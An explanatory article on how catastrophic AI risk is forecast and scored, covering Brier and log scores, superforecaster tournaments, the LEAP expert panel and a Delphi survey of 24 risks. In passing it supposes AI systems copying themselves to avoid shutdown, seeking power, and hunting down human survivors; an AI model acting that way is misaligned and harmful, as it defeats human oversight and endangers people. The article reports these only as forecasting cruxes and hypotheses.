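# Forecasting catastrophic AI risk with expert panels and AI systems: how the estimates are made and tested

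## What a risk forecast is and how forecasts are scored

A forecast of catastrophic AI risk is a probability that AI will cause harm of a given size by a given date. Researchers collect these probabilities from AI specialists, from people with a record of accurate forecasting and, since 2026, from AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports figures from an expert panel and from AI models. The institute runs both the panel and the model forecasts. In May and June 2026, the panel put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. On 10 September, the forecast from a group of four AI models was 6%. This threefold difference is large, because a catastrophe here means the death of about a tenth of humanity or more. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to compare the two figures with.

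### Probability, resolution and calibration

A probability for a one-time event, such as an AI catastrophe before 2050, expresses a degree of belief. A forecaster who gives 6% considers the event about as likely as drawing one of six marked balls from an urn of a hundred. Anyone can check a coin's probability of landing heads by tossing it many times, but the years to 2050 will happen only once. That one outcome cannot prove the forecast right or wrong, because a 6% event usually does not happen but sometimes does. A long series of forecasts is more informative. If about 6% of the events to which a forecaster gave 6% happened, there is some reason to trust the forecaster's probabilities. If 30% of them happened, the forecaster's 6% meant something closer to 30%.

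This kind of checking works only on questions that have definite answers. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock took up the problem in the 1980s, when he noticed that respected Cold War analysts disagreed about fundamentals and that nobody was keeping score. A warning that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis can't be proved wrong, because it gives no date and doesn't define a crisis. Forecasting researchers therefore write down beforehand what will count as a yes, which source will decide it, and when. Settling the question under those criteria is called resolution.

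*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced an ongoing test of forecasting ability. One question template is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% over the current month's value by a set date, as recorded in a public database of conflict events. Resolution dates run from one week to ten years ahead. Other questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Until one of those questions resolves, the test provisionally scores each forecast against the latest crowd estimate on the site. It then replaces the provisional score with a final one.

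Once enough questions have resolved, researchers can check a forecaster's calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the occasions on which they gave a probability *p*, the event happened in a share *p* of them. A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little. If it rains on 60 of 200 days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the forecast to decide when to carry an umbrella. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) makes the general point that always reporting an event's overall frequency, or base rate, can satisfy calibration completely and still be useless for choosing what to do on a particular occasion.

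The constant forecaster lacks sharpness, the degree to which forecasts move away from the base rate. A second forecaster might give 90% on 50 of the 200 days, with rain on 45 of them, and 10% on the other 150, with rain on 15. This forecaster is also calibrated, and separates the wet days from the dry ones fairly well. Sharpness has no value by itself, since anyone can produce it by giving 0% or 100% at random. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) therefore says that forecasters should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

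### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

To rank forecasters, researchers need a single number that reflects both qualities. The most common is the Brier score. For a forecast probability *p* and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not,

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2 .$$

A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and the forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions. Answering 50% to every question yields 0.25. In the 200-day example, the constant forecaster averages 0.21 and the sharper colleague 0.09, although both are perfectly calibrated.

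The main alternative is the logarithmic score:

$$\text{Log score} = -\,y \ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p) .$$

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for any given outcome, so the score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The 70% forecast scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if it rains and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) gives an intuition for using the logarithm. If the events are independent, multiplying the probabilities a forecaster gave to each actual outcome gives the probability they assigned to the whole course of events. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum without changing the forecasters' ranking. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the website Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and the website Metaculus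 uses the logarithmic score.

The reason for preferring these formulas to simpler ones is that they give forecasters no incentive to misstate their beliefs. Consider the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without the square. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying so, but only 0.30 for claiming certainty. The rule pays for exaggeration. Under the Brier score, someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of

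$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q) .$$

The last term does not depend on the reported probability. The term before it is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected penalty. The expected logarithmic score is also lowest only when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call rules with this property strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 sought a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and credit the logarithmic version to I. J. Good in 1952. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a paper on fast decision models, illustrates the property with the following calculation, in which the true probability is 70%.

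| Probability reported by someone who believes 70% | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 99% | 0.294 | 1.389 |

The two scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 99% to an event that fails to happen receives a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a logarithmic score of 4.6. The logarithmic score has no maximum, so a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens receives an infinite penalty, which later forecasts cannot offset.

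*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares four services that issued daily probabilities of solar flares in 2016 and 2017. It splits each service's average Brier score into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for discrimination (how well the forecasts separate events from non-events), plus a term for the difficulty of the questions, which is the same for every service. For a calibrated forecaster, more sharpness means more discrimination. The difficulty term, 0.211, is also the score that a constant base-rate forecast would have received. The US weather agency NOAA came first with 0.006 − 0.073 + 0.211 = 0.144. The Korean service was almost as well calibrated, with a penalty of 0.007, but received less than half as much credit for discrimination and scored 0.184. Trinity College Dublin's forecasts discriminated better than the Korean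 ones but were worse calibrated, and scored 0.193. The Korean service thus ranks above Dublin on the Brier score, but below it on the logarithmic score, where the Korean service's average is infinite.

Whether one such error should ruin a forecaster's score is a matter of judgment. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, thought it unacceptable to give so much weight to small differences between small probabilities. But forecasts of catastrophic risk deal mostly with small probabilities. If one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.1%, another gives it 1%, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.998 and 0.980, while their logarithmic scores are 6.9 and 4.6. The tenfold difference between their probabilities would matter to a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, but it has little effect on the Brier score.

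### The forecasters

Scoring made it possible to select people for accuracy instead of reputation. Tetlock collected checkable predictions from political and economic experts for years, and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that specialists did barely better than chance. He and the psychologist Barbara Mellers then led the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. The project identified its most accurate participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that Good Judgment Inc., a company that grew out of the project, still adds people to the pool when they do very well on Good Judgment Open. The paper credits Mellers and colleagues with finding that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years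 of geopolitical questions, which suggests that their first results weren't just luck. Their skill is limited, though. ForecastBench reports accuracy on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight and 50 is what a person gets by answering 50% every time. Harford gives the typical superforecaster's score as 68.9 and the ordinary person's as 62.8. A forecaster would also score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't.

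To get a forecast from an AI system, researchers give a large language model a question with its deadline and resolution criteria, and the model generates an answer that contains a percentage. At each step in generating the answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and the software selects one. The percentage is generated in the same way, so a second run may give a different one. Training uses the logarithmic score to grade the model's probabilities against the fragment that actually came next. These probabilities are about wording, though, and a model that predicts the next word well may still give poor probabilities for events.

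A model's forecast depends heavily on what other information the model has. Karger and colleagues tested models both with and without retrieved news articles. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes the project behind the 6% figure, in which each model chooses its own web searches, processes the pages it finds and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of its main sources. Developers can also train a model on the outcomes of past questions to minimise its Brier or logarithmic score, which pushes its stated probabilities towards calibration. None of these procedures guarantees an accurate forecast, so researchers have to test a model's accuracy as they do a person's, by scoring its forecasts on questions that resolve.

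### Catastrophe, extinction and smaller harms

Public discussion often lumps several outcomes together as P(doom), short for "probability of doom". The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a narrower definition, in which a global catastrophe is the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. With a world population of around eight billion, that means more than 800 million deaths, though most people could still survive.

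Extinction means that nobody survives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave a probability of extinction in 2026 when he wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes his statement near the AI models' forecasts of catastrophe, which is a different outcome. An event that kills everyone also kills a tenth of everyone, so a person's probability of catastrophe should be at least as high as their probability of extinction over the same period. Hubinger therefore disagrees with the expert panel more than a comparison of "over 10%" with "2%" suggests, because his figure is for a more extreme outcome over a shorter period.

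The panel also forecast far smaller but still serious harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage. The AI models forecast cumulative harm at several thresholds, one of which is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages. Economic losses alone can meet either definition, so a high probability is not necessarily a prediction of mass death.

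These distinctions matter for scoring because every method described above needs outcomes. Tetlock's remedy for vague experts was to fix a measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford observes that for the death of all humans this "is not wholly satisfactory as a tactic". Nobody would be left to record the result. A catastrophe short of extinction would leave survivors to score the forecasts, but the question about 2050 will resolve only once, and possibly not for decades. If no catastrophe occurs, the 2% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.0004 and the 6% forecast 0.0036. A gap that small on a single question is almost no evidence about which forecaster understood the risk better. Smaller harms are likely to supply outcomes much sooner, so forecasters can build a record on them, but a good record on events that kill dozens may not carry over to events that kill hundreds of millions.

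## How panels of experts and superforecasters estimate AI risk

Researchers cannot yet score forecasts of an AI catastrophe, so they try to improve how they collect them. They choose participants carefully, pay them to think hard, and have people who disagree read each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute has run three such projects on AI risk: a large tournament in 2022, a smaller and more intensive debate in 2023, and a panel that has answered regular surveys since 2025.

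### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournaments that produced the superforecasters relied on quick feedback. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The institute designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, to try to address these problems. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements.

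The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read another team's work. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

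The organizers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the long-run questions they used reciprocal scoring, which pays participants for correctly predicting what other participants will answer. They also rewarded accurate forecasts of nearer events and arguments that persuaded others. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that these incentives probably did not distort the results, because most of the money was for things other than predicting extinction and participants had little to gain by adjusting a probability that was already tiny.

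Catastrophe had the meaning given earlier, and extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined. In the AI rows below, "experts" refers only to the AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
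| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The 12% figure comes from a secondary source, the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its other AI figures differ slightly from the institute's own, so the 12% is a little less trustworthy than the rest of the table.

Experts and superforecasters differed by about a factor of two on the probability of catastrophe from any cause, but by a factor of eight on extinction from AI. The gap on AI extinction was even wider for earlier dates. For 2050, the median was 1.1% among experts and 0.03% among superforecasters. For 2030, the medians were 0.02% and 0.0001%, a 200-fold difference. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but they thought AI was about five times as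 likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Alexander suggests this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors, while a nuclear war would leave people alive in bunkers and on remote islands.

Estimates varied more within each group than between the two groups' medians. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero answer, the highest estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts who answered the question gave estimates ranging from roughly one in a thousand to near certainty. Because the experts' estimates were so spread out, a slightly different set of experts could have produced a median quite different from 3%.

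People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. We would not expect this if the AI forecasts depended only on knowledge of AI, so some of the variation probably reflects a general readiness to believe in catastrophe. Despite the low estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organizers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks.

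### Why few minds changed

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's forecasts, despite incentives to share the best arguments. The institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and according to Astral Codex Ten they mostly kept their forecasts.

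Some of the reasons are mundane. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which left fewer specialists to persuade others. Those who stayed argued mainly in comment threads. In replies to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime. This participant's dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another participant kept wanting to set up calls to discuss the assumptions behind a disagreement.

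Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organizers had spread the debate over too many questions. The tournament had 59, and each participant was supposed to concentrate on at least 15. He would have preferred to spend the time on a few points, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was another round of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he could not get them to look more closely. His main success was with someone who doubted that an AI could understand causality, after he referred them to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he met, although he saw only a small fraction of the participants.

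A more basic obstacle was how far away the outcome was. In a geopolitical tournament, a forecaster who holds on to a bad argument gets a bad score within months. Nothing that happened between June and October 2022 could prove anyone wrong about 2100, so both sides could listen to each other's arguments and keep their views without penalty.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 the institute recruited 11 AI skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI. The concerned participants were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by people in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI risk as one of its main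 causes. Over eight weeks the two groups read background material, made forecasts, and exchanged views in writing and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was about existential catastrophe by 2100, which covers extinction and the collapse of civilization. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the other side's arguments. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so the disagreement does not seem to have come from misunderstanding.

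Despite these differences, both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (90% for the median skeptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). They also gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within a thousand years. The concerned group put most of that probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread it more evenly over the millennium. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world in 2045, and the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

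To find out what might bring their views together sooner, participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100. These questions would usually resolve by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI can, for example, copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. Skeptics would take a real demonstration much more seriously than a theoretical argument, and several more years of progress without one would give concerned participants some comfort. Most other cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group's top questions were about AI alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Questions about near-term economic effects, a common subject of public debate, were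 not strong cruxes for either group.

The institute calculated that one of the best questions would narrow the gap by about 5% when it resolves, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points that separated the median pair. An invented example shows why the effect is so small. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 20%, thinks the question has a 50% chance of resolving yes, and would move to 22% after a yes and 18% after a no. A skeptic puts the risk at 0.1%, gives yes a 10% chance, and would move to 0.5% after a yes and just under 0.06% after a no. To be consistent, each person's current estimate must equal the average of their two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely they think each answer is, and these do. A yes would widen the gap from 19.9 points to 21.5, because the concerned person moves further than the skeptic. A no would narrow it to 17.9. If the true chance of a yes is 30%,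 midway between their two views, the expected gap is 19.0 points, a reduction of a little less than 5%.

The institute had hoped to find better cruxes, and later ones may resolve more of the disagreement. But it notes that if a single near-term question could resolve most of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This suggests that participants relied on the judgment of people they trust as well as on the arguments.

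### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Forecasts from a one-off tournament go out of date, and the participants in 2022 had not yet seen ChatGPT. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, or LEAP, describes a standing panel that the institute launched in June 2025 to survey the same people about once a month. Its 339 experts are highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists. The institute sought out people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Not everyone takes part every time, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts and 58 superforecasters.

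The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, including time spent writing down reasons. When the answer is a quantity, panelists give a best guess and a range by naming the values they think it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The institute can then separate experts' uncertainty about their own answers, which accounted for 49% of the total variation, from disagreement among experts, which accounted for the rest. As an example of disagreement, a quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in more than half of new-drug revenue in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%.

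*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring among the weaknesses of expert surveys. It suggests that surveying the same people repeatedly may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise. If a survey of new people gives a higher number, the cause may only be that different people answered. LEAP surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it can compare each panelist's answers over time, but it cannot correct for who agreed to join.

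The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks. The smaller harm event had a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median probability for this event was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public. Both experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a rough 31% chance by that year. Panelists most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

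The panel made conditional forecasts of a global catastrophe caused by AI, estimating its probability if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
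|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute says rapid progress increases risk roughly fivefold. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figures differ more than twelvefold. One possible reason is that the scenarios only describe AI up to 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, a catastrophe before then would have to come from systems not much better than today's, but powerful AI would still have decades to arrive before 2050 or 2100. Small changes in very low probabilities can also change their ratio a lot. If the median expert had said 0.2% instead of 0.08% for the slow-progress scenario, the 2030 ratio would also have been five.

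The conditional figures also limit what the overall risk can be, because a consistent forecaster's overall probability is the average across all the scenarios, weighted by how likely each one is. In LEAP's first wave the average expert gave slow progress a 28% chance and rapid progress 23%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. Suppose that the risk under moderate progress, *m*, lies somewhere between the risks under the other two. The overall risk by 2050 is then

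$$0.28 \times 1\% + 0.49 \times m + 0.23 \times 5\% .$$

That comes to 1.9% if *m* is 1%, as under slow progress, and to 3.9% if *m* is 5%, as under rapid progress. The estimate is rough because it mixes medians with averages from a survey nine months older. The blogger titotal also argues, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, that respondents probably misread the question about the scenarios. The estimate still shows that the rapid-progress scenario accounts for between 30% and 60% of the risk, depending on *m*, despite having less than a quarter of the weight.

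The difference between the columns can't be attributed to faster AI alone, because a world with rapid progress may differ from a slow one in other ways that affect the risk. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller warning events to prompt protective rules first. The panel also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the century's total risk to AI under rapid progress, compared with roughly 30% under slow progress.

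The next wave covered benefits instead and did not update the risk figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports answers collected from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The median expert expected 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. These experts expect the largest gains in the scenario with the highest risk.

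### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

The experts on these panels may be unusually worried about AI, because people who think an AI catastrophe is a fantasy have little reason to spend months debating it, and even less to make a career of studying it. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts but 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Selection of this kind can have a large effect. At a meeting for people who work on existential risk, 59 respondents gave a median of 25% for human extinction by 2100, about four times the figure from the tournament's experts. For the 2023 collaboration, the institute chose the concerned participants for their concern, so their 20% estimate can't be generalized to AI experts as a whole.

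LEAP offers a partial test for self-selection, because the institute picked its experts for their prominence. Their medians for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 were 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, so a consistent unconditional forecast should fall between the two. The tournament's AI experts gave 12% in 2022 under essentially the same definition of a catastrophe. AI has advanced quickly since then, which if anything should have raised estimates. The lower estimates from LEAP's broader panel therefore suggest that self-selection had inflated the tournament's figure, although the surveys also differed in their questions and in how long people spent on them.

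Selection cannot be the whole explanation, because forecasters without special expertise also disagree with each other. In the summer of 2022, users of the forecasting website Metaculus put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, while the tournament's superforecasters put it at 9%. Alexander attributes the gap to Metaculus's popularity with people who already worry about such risks. If he is right, experience in forecasting does not by itself lead people to low estimates.

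There is more evidence for superforecasters' reliance on base rates. They usually start from how often similar things have happened and then adjust for the details of the case. The two groups in the tournament gave fairly similar estimates for events with a good historical record. For severe natural pandemics, on which there are centuries of data, Alexander gives 8% for the experts and 4% for the superforecasters. The large gaps were on events that have never happened. In the 2023 collaboration, the skeptics likewise started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that arguments with many steps help much in predicting the future.

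The concerned group also reasoned from the past, noting that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones, as when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out. Both sides thus had a base rate, but they disagreed about which history applies to AI, and no amount of data on mammals or earlier technologies can settle that. Some readers of the institute's account sided with the skeptics, arguing that long chains of argument about the future usually turn out to be wrong and that anyone who predicts a break with precedent bears the burden of proof. This is a good reason to start from a low number, but it does not determine how low. A forecaster who thinks such arguments fail nineteen times in twenty would still estimate something like 5%, far above the skeptics' 0.12%.

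Different expectations about AI progress are the easiest explanation to test, but the case for it has weakened over time. In 2022 it had some support. Superforecasters expected an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test in 2060, while experts expected it in 2045, and McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact was about how powerful AI would become this century. Yet the two groups gave similar forecasts of AI performance on three standard benchmarks in 2030. After the tournament, the organizers asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, would exist by 2070. Their median forecast for AI-caused extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, which was still only a third of what AI experts had said without that assumption.

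By 2026, experts and superforecasters had nearly converged in their views of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a LEAP wave from April and May. The median forecaster in each group gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters' views of how much AI will change society by 2040 had also shifted more than experts' since the previous summer. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) finds that superforecasters had underestimated progress more than experts had.

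If superforecasters and experts had disagreed mainly because they had different expectations about progress, superforecasters should by now be about as worried as experts. They are slightly more worried than experts about the smaller harm event. The institute's summary of the ninth wave gives only the experts' medians for a global catastrophe, so it does not show whether the gap has closed there too. The 2023 collaboration suggests that it might not have. Its skeptics and concerned participants already agreed that powerful AI was coming, but disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Past accuracy on shorter-run questions does not help in choosing between superforecasters and experts, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two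 groups had been almost equally accurate in the tournament.

### Individual estimates

The best-known probabilities come from individuals, and most are higher than the panels' medians. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes within a century at about one in six. Alexander put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 33%, then lowered it to between 20% and 25% after reading the tournament's results.

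These figures often measure different things. Amodei's estimate has no deadline or threshold of harm, so nobody could check whether it came true, and it does not necessarily conflict with the panels' much lower medians. In 2023, the skeptics gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, but a 30% chance of a broader set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade is easier to compare. It is at least twice the median LEAP expert's forecast of a catastrophe by 2050, even when that forecast assumes rapid progress.

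Public statements are also a skewed sample. People who think the danger is real have a reason to announce a number, and high numbers get news coverage. Skeptics are less likely to offer one. The AI scientist Yann LeCun declined to give a figure, saying only that extinction by AI was less likely than extinction by an asteroid. The philosopher David Thorstad, when pressed, gave 0.00002% for AI-caused catastrophe by 2070. Both Thorstad and Amodei are still within the range of opinion on the panels. Some of the tournament's AI experts were almost certain of extinction, and more than a tenth of its superforecasters gave estimates lower than Thorstad's.

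## How definitions and question wording change the estimates

Published forecasts of AI catastrophe can differ more than thirtyfold for the same year. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. LEAP's experts put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2030 at about 0.3%. Some of this gap may be real disagreement, but much of it comes from differences between the questions.

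### The Delphi study of 24 risks

The core team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method. Experts gave anonymous estimates in September 2025. In October and November, they saw the group's answers and written reasons and could revise their own estimates. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

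For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The scale described each level in ten areas of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
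| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Harm in any one area could be enough to reach a level, but harms at the same level don't always seem equally severe. Election interference shares a level with a $10,000 loss, and the researchers suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which is grouped with one million deaths, might belong with 100 million. After a pilot with six experts, the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold for financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the level below unchanged, so a $50 billion loss fits no level.

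When the experts assumed that companies and governments would add no new AI safeguards, their mean probability of catastrophe was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for concentration of power and 12.8% for false information. When they assumed cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The count of 18 risks above 10% without new safeguards is uncertain. The 95% interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, which includes 10%. Saeri and colleagues chose 10% only as a reference level, and they note that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it.

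### What explains the gap with LEAP

| | Delphi study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths needed | More than 1 million | More than 10% of people alive, or about 800 million |
| Other ways to qualify | $100 billion in losses, or extreme harm in any of eight other areas | None |
| What one forecast covers | One of 24 kinds of risk | Any catastrophe caused by AI |
| Assumed safeguards | None beyond existing practice | Left to the forecaster |
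| Published figure | Mean | Median |
| Respondents | AI risk specialists, rating their own fields | Prominent scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists |

The threshold matters most. The Delphi study's threshold for deaths alone is about 800 times lower, so its estimates should be higher. Its financial criterion may raise them even more. LEAP used the same $100 billion figure for its smaller harm event, which the median expert thought more likely than not by 2050, although 50 deaths would also count. Some risks may already be close to the financial threshold. One Delphi expert doubted that modest safeguards could keep the cost of discriminatory AI, in areas such as recruitment, insurance and loans, under $20 billion a year. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years. The published scale has no rule on whether to add up losses over time or count only single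 events.

Nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% refers to mass death, because the experts gave one set of points per risk and did not divide it among the ten areas. For example, the mean probability of catastrophe from environmental harm was 12% even with safeguards, about the same as for dangerous capabilities. It is hard to see how the energy use of data centers could kill a million people by 2030, so these raters probably had some other kind of catastrophe in mind, but we can't tell which kind from their ratings.

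The assumed safeguards lowered the estimate for dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12% and the estimate for competition between AI developers from 16.6% to 7%. If LEAP's experts had such safeguards in mind, that would account for a factor of about two in the difference between the forecasts. The deadline explains almost none of the difference, since both forecasts end in 2030.

The difference in scope should raise LEAP's figure relative to the single-risk forecasts, because LEAP's covers every AI cause at once. Suppose that 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 10% if they all describe the same event, and 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, if they are independent. Neither assumption is realistic, and MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warns against combining the figures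 because the categories overlap. But an overall figure could not be lower than the highest single-risk figure, so it would be at least as far above LEAP's.

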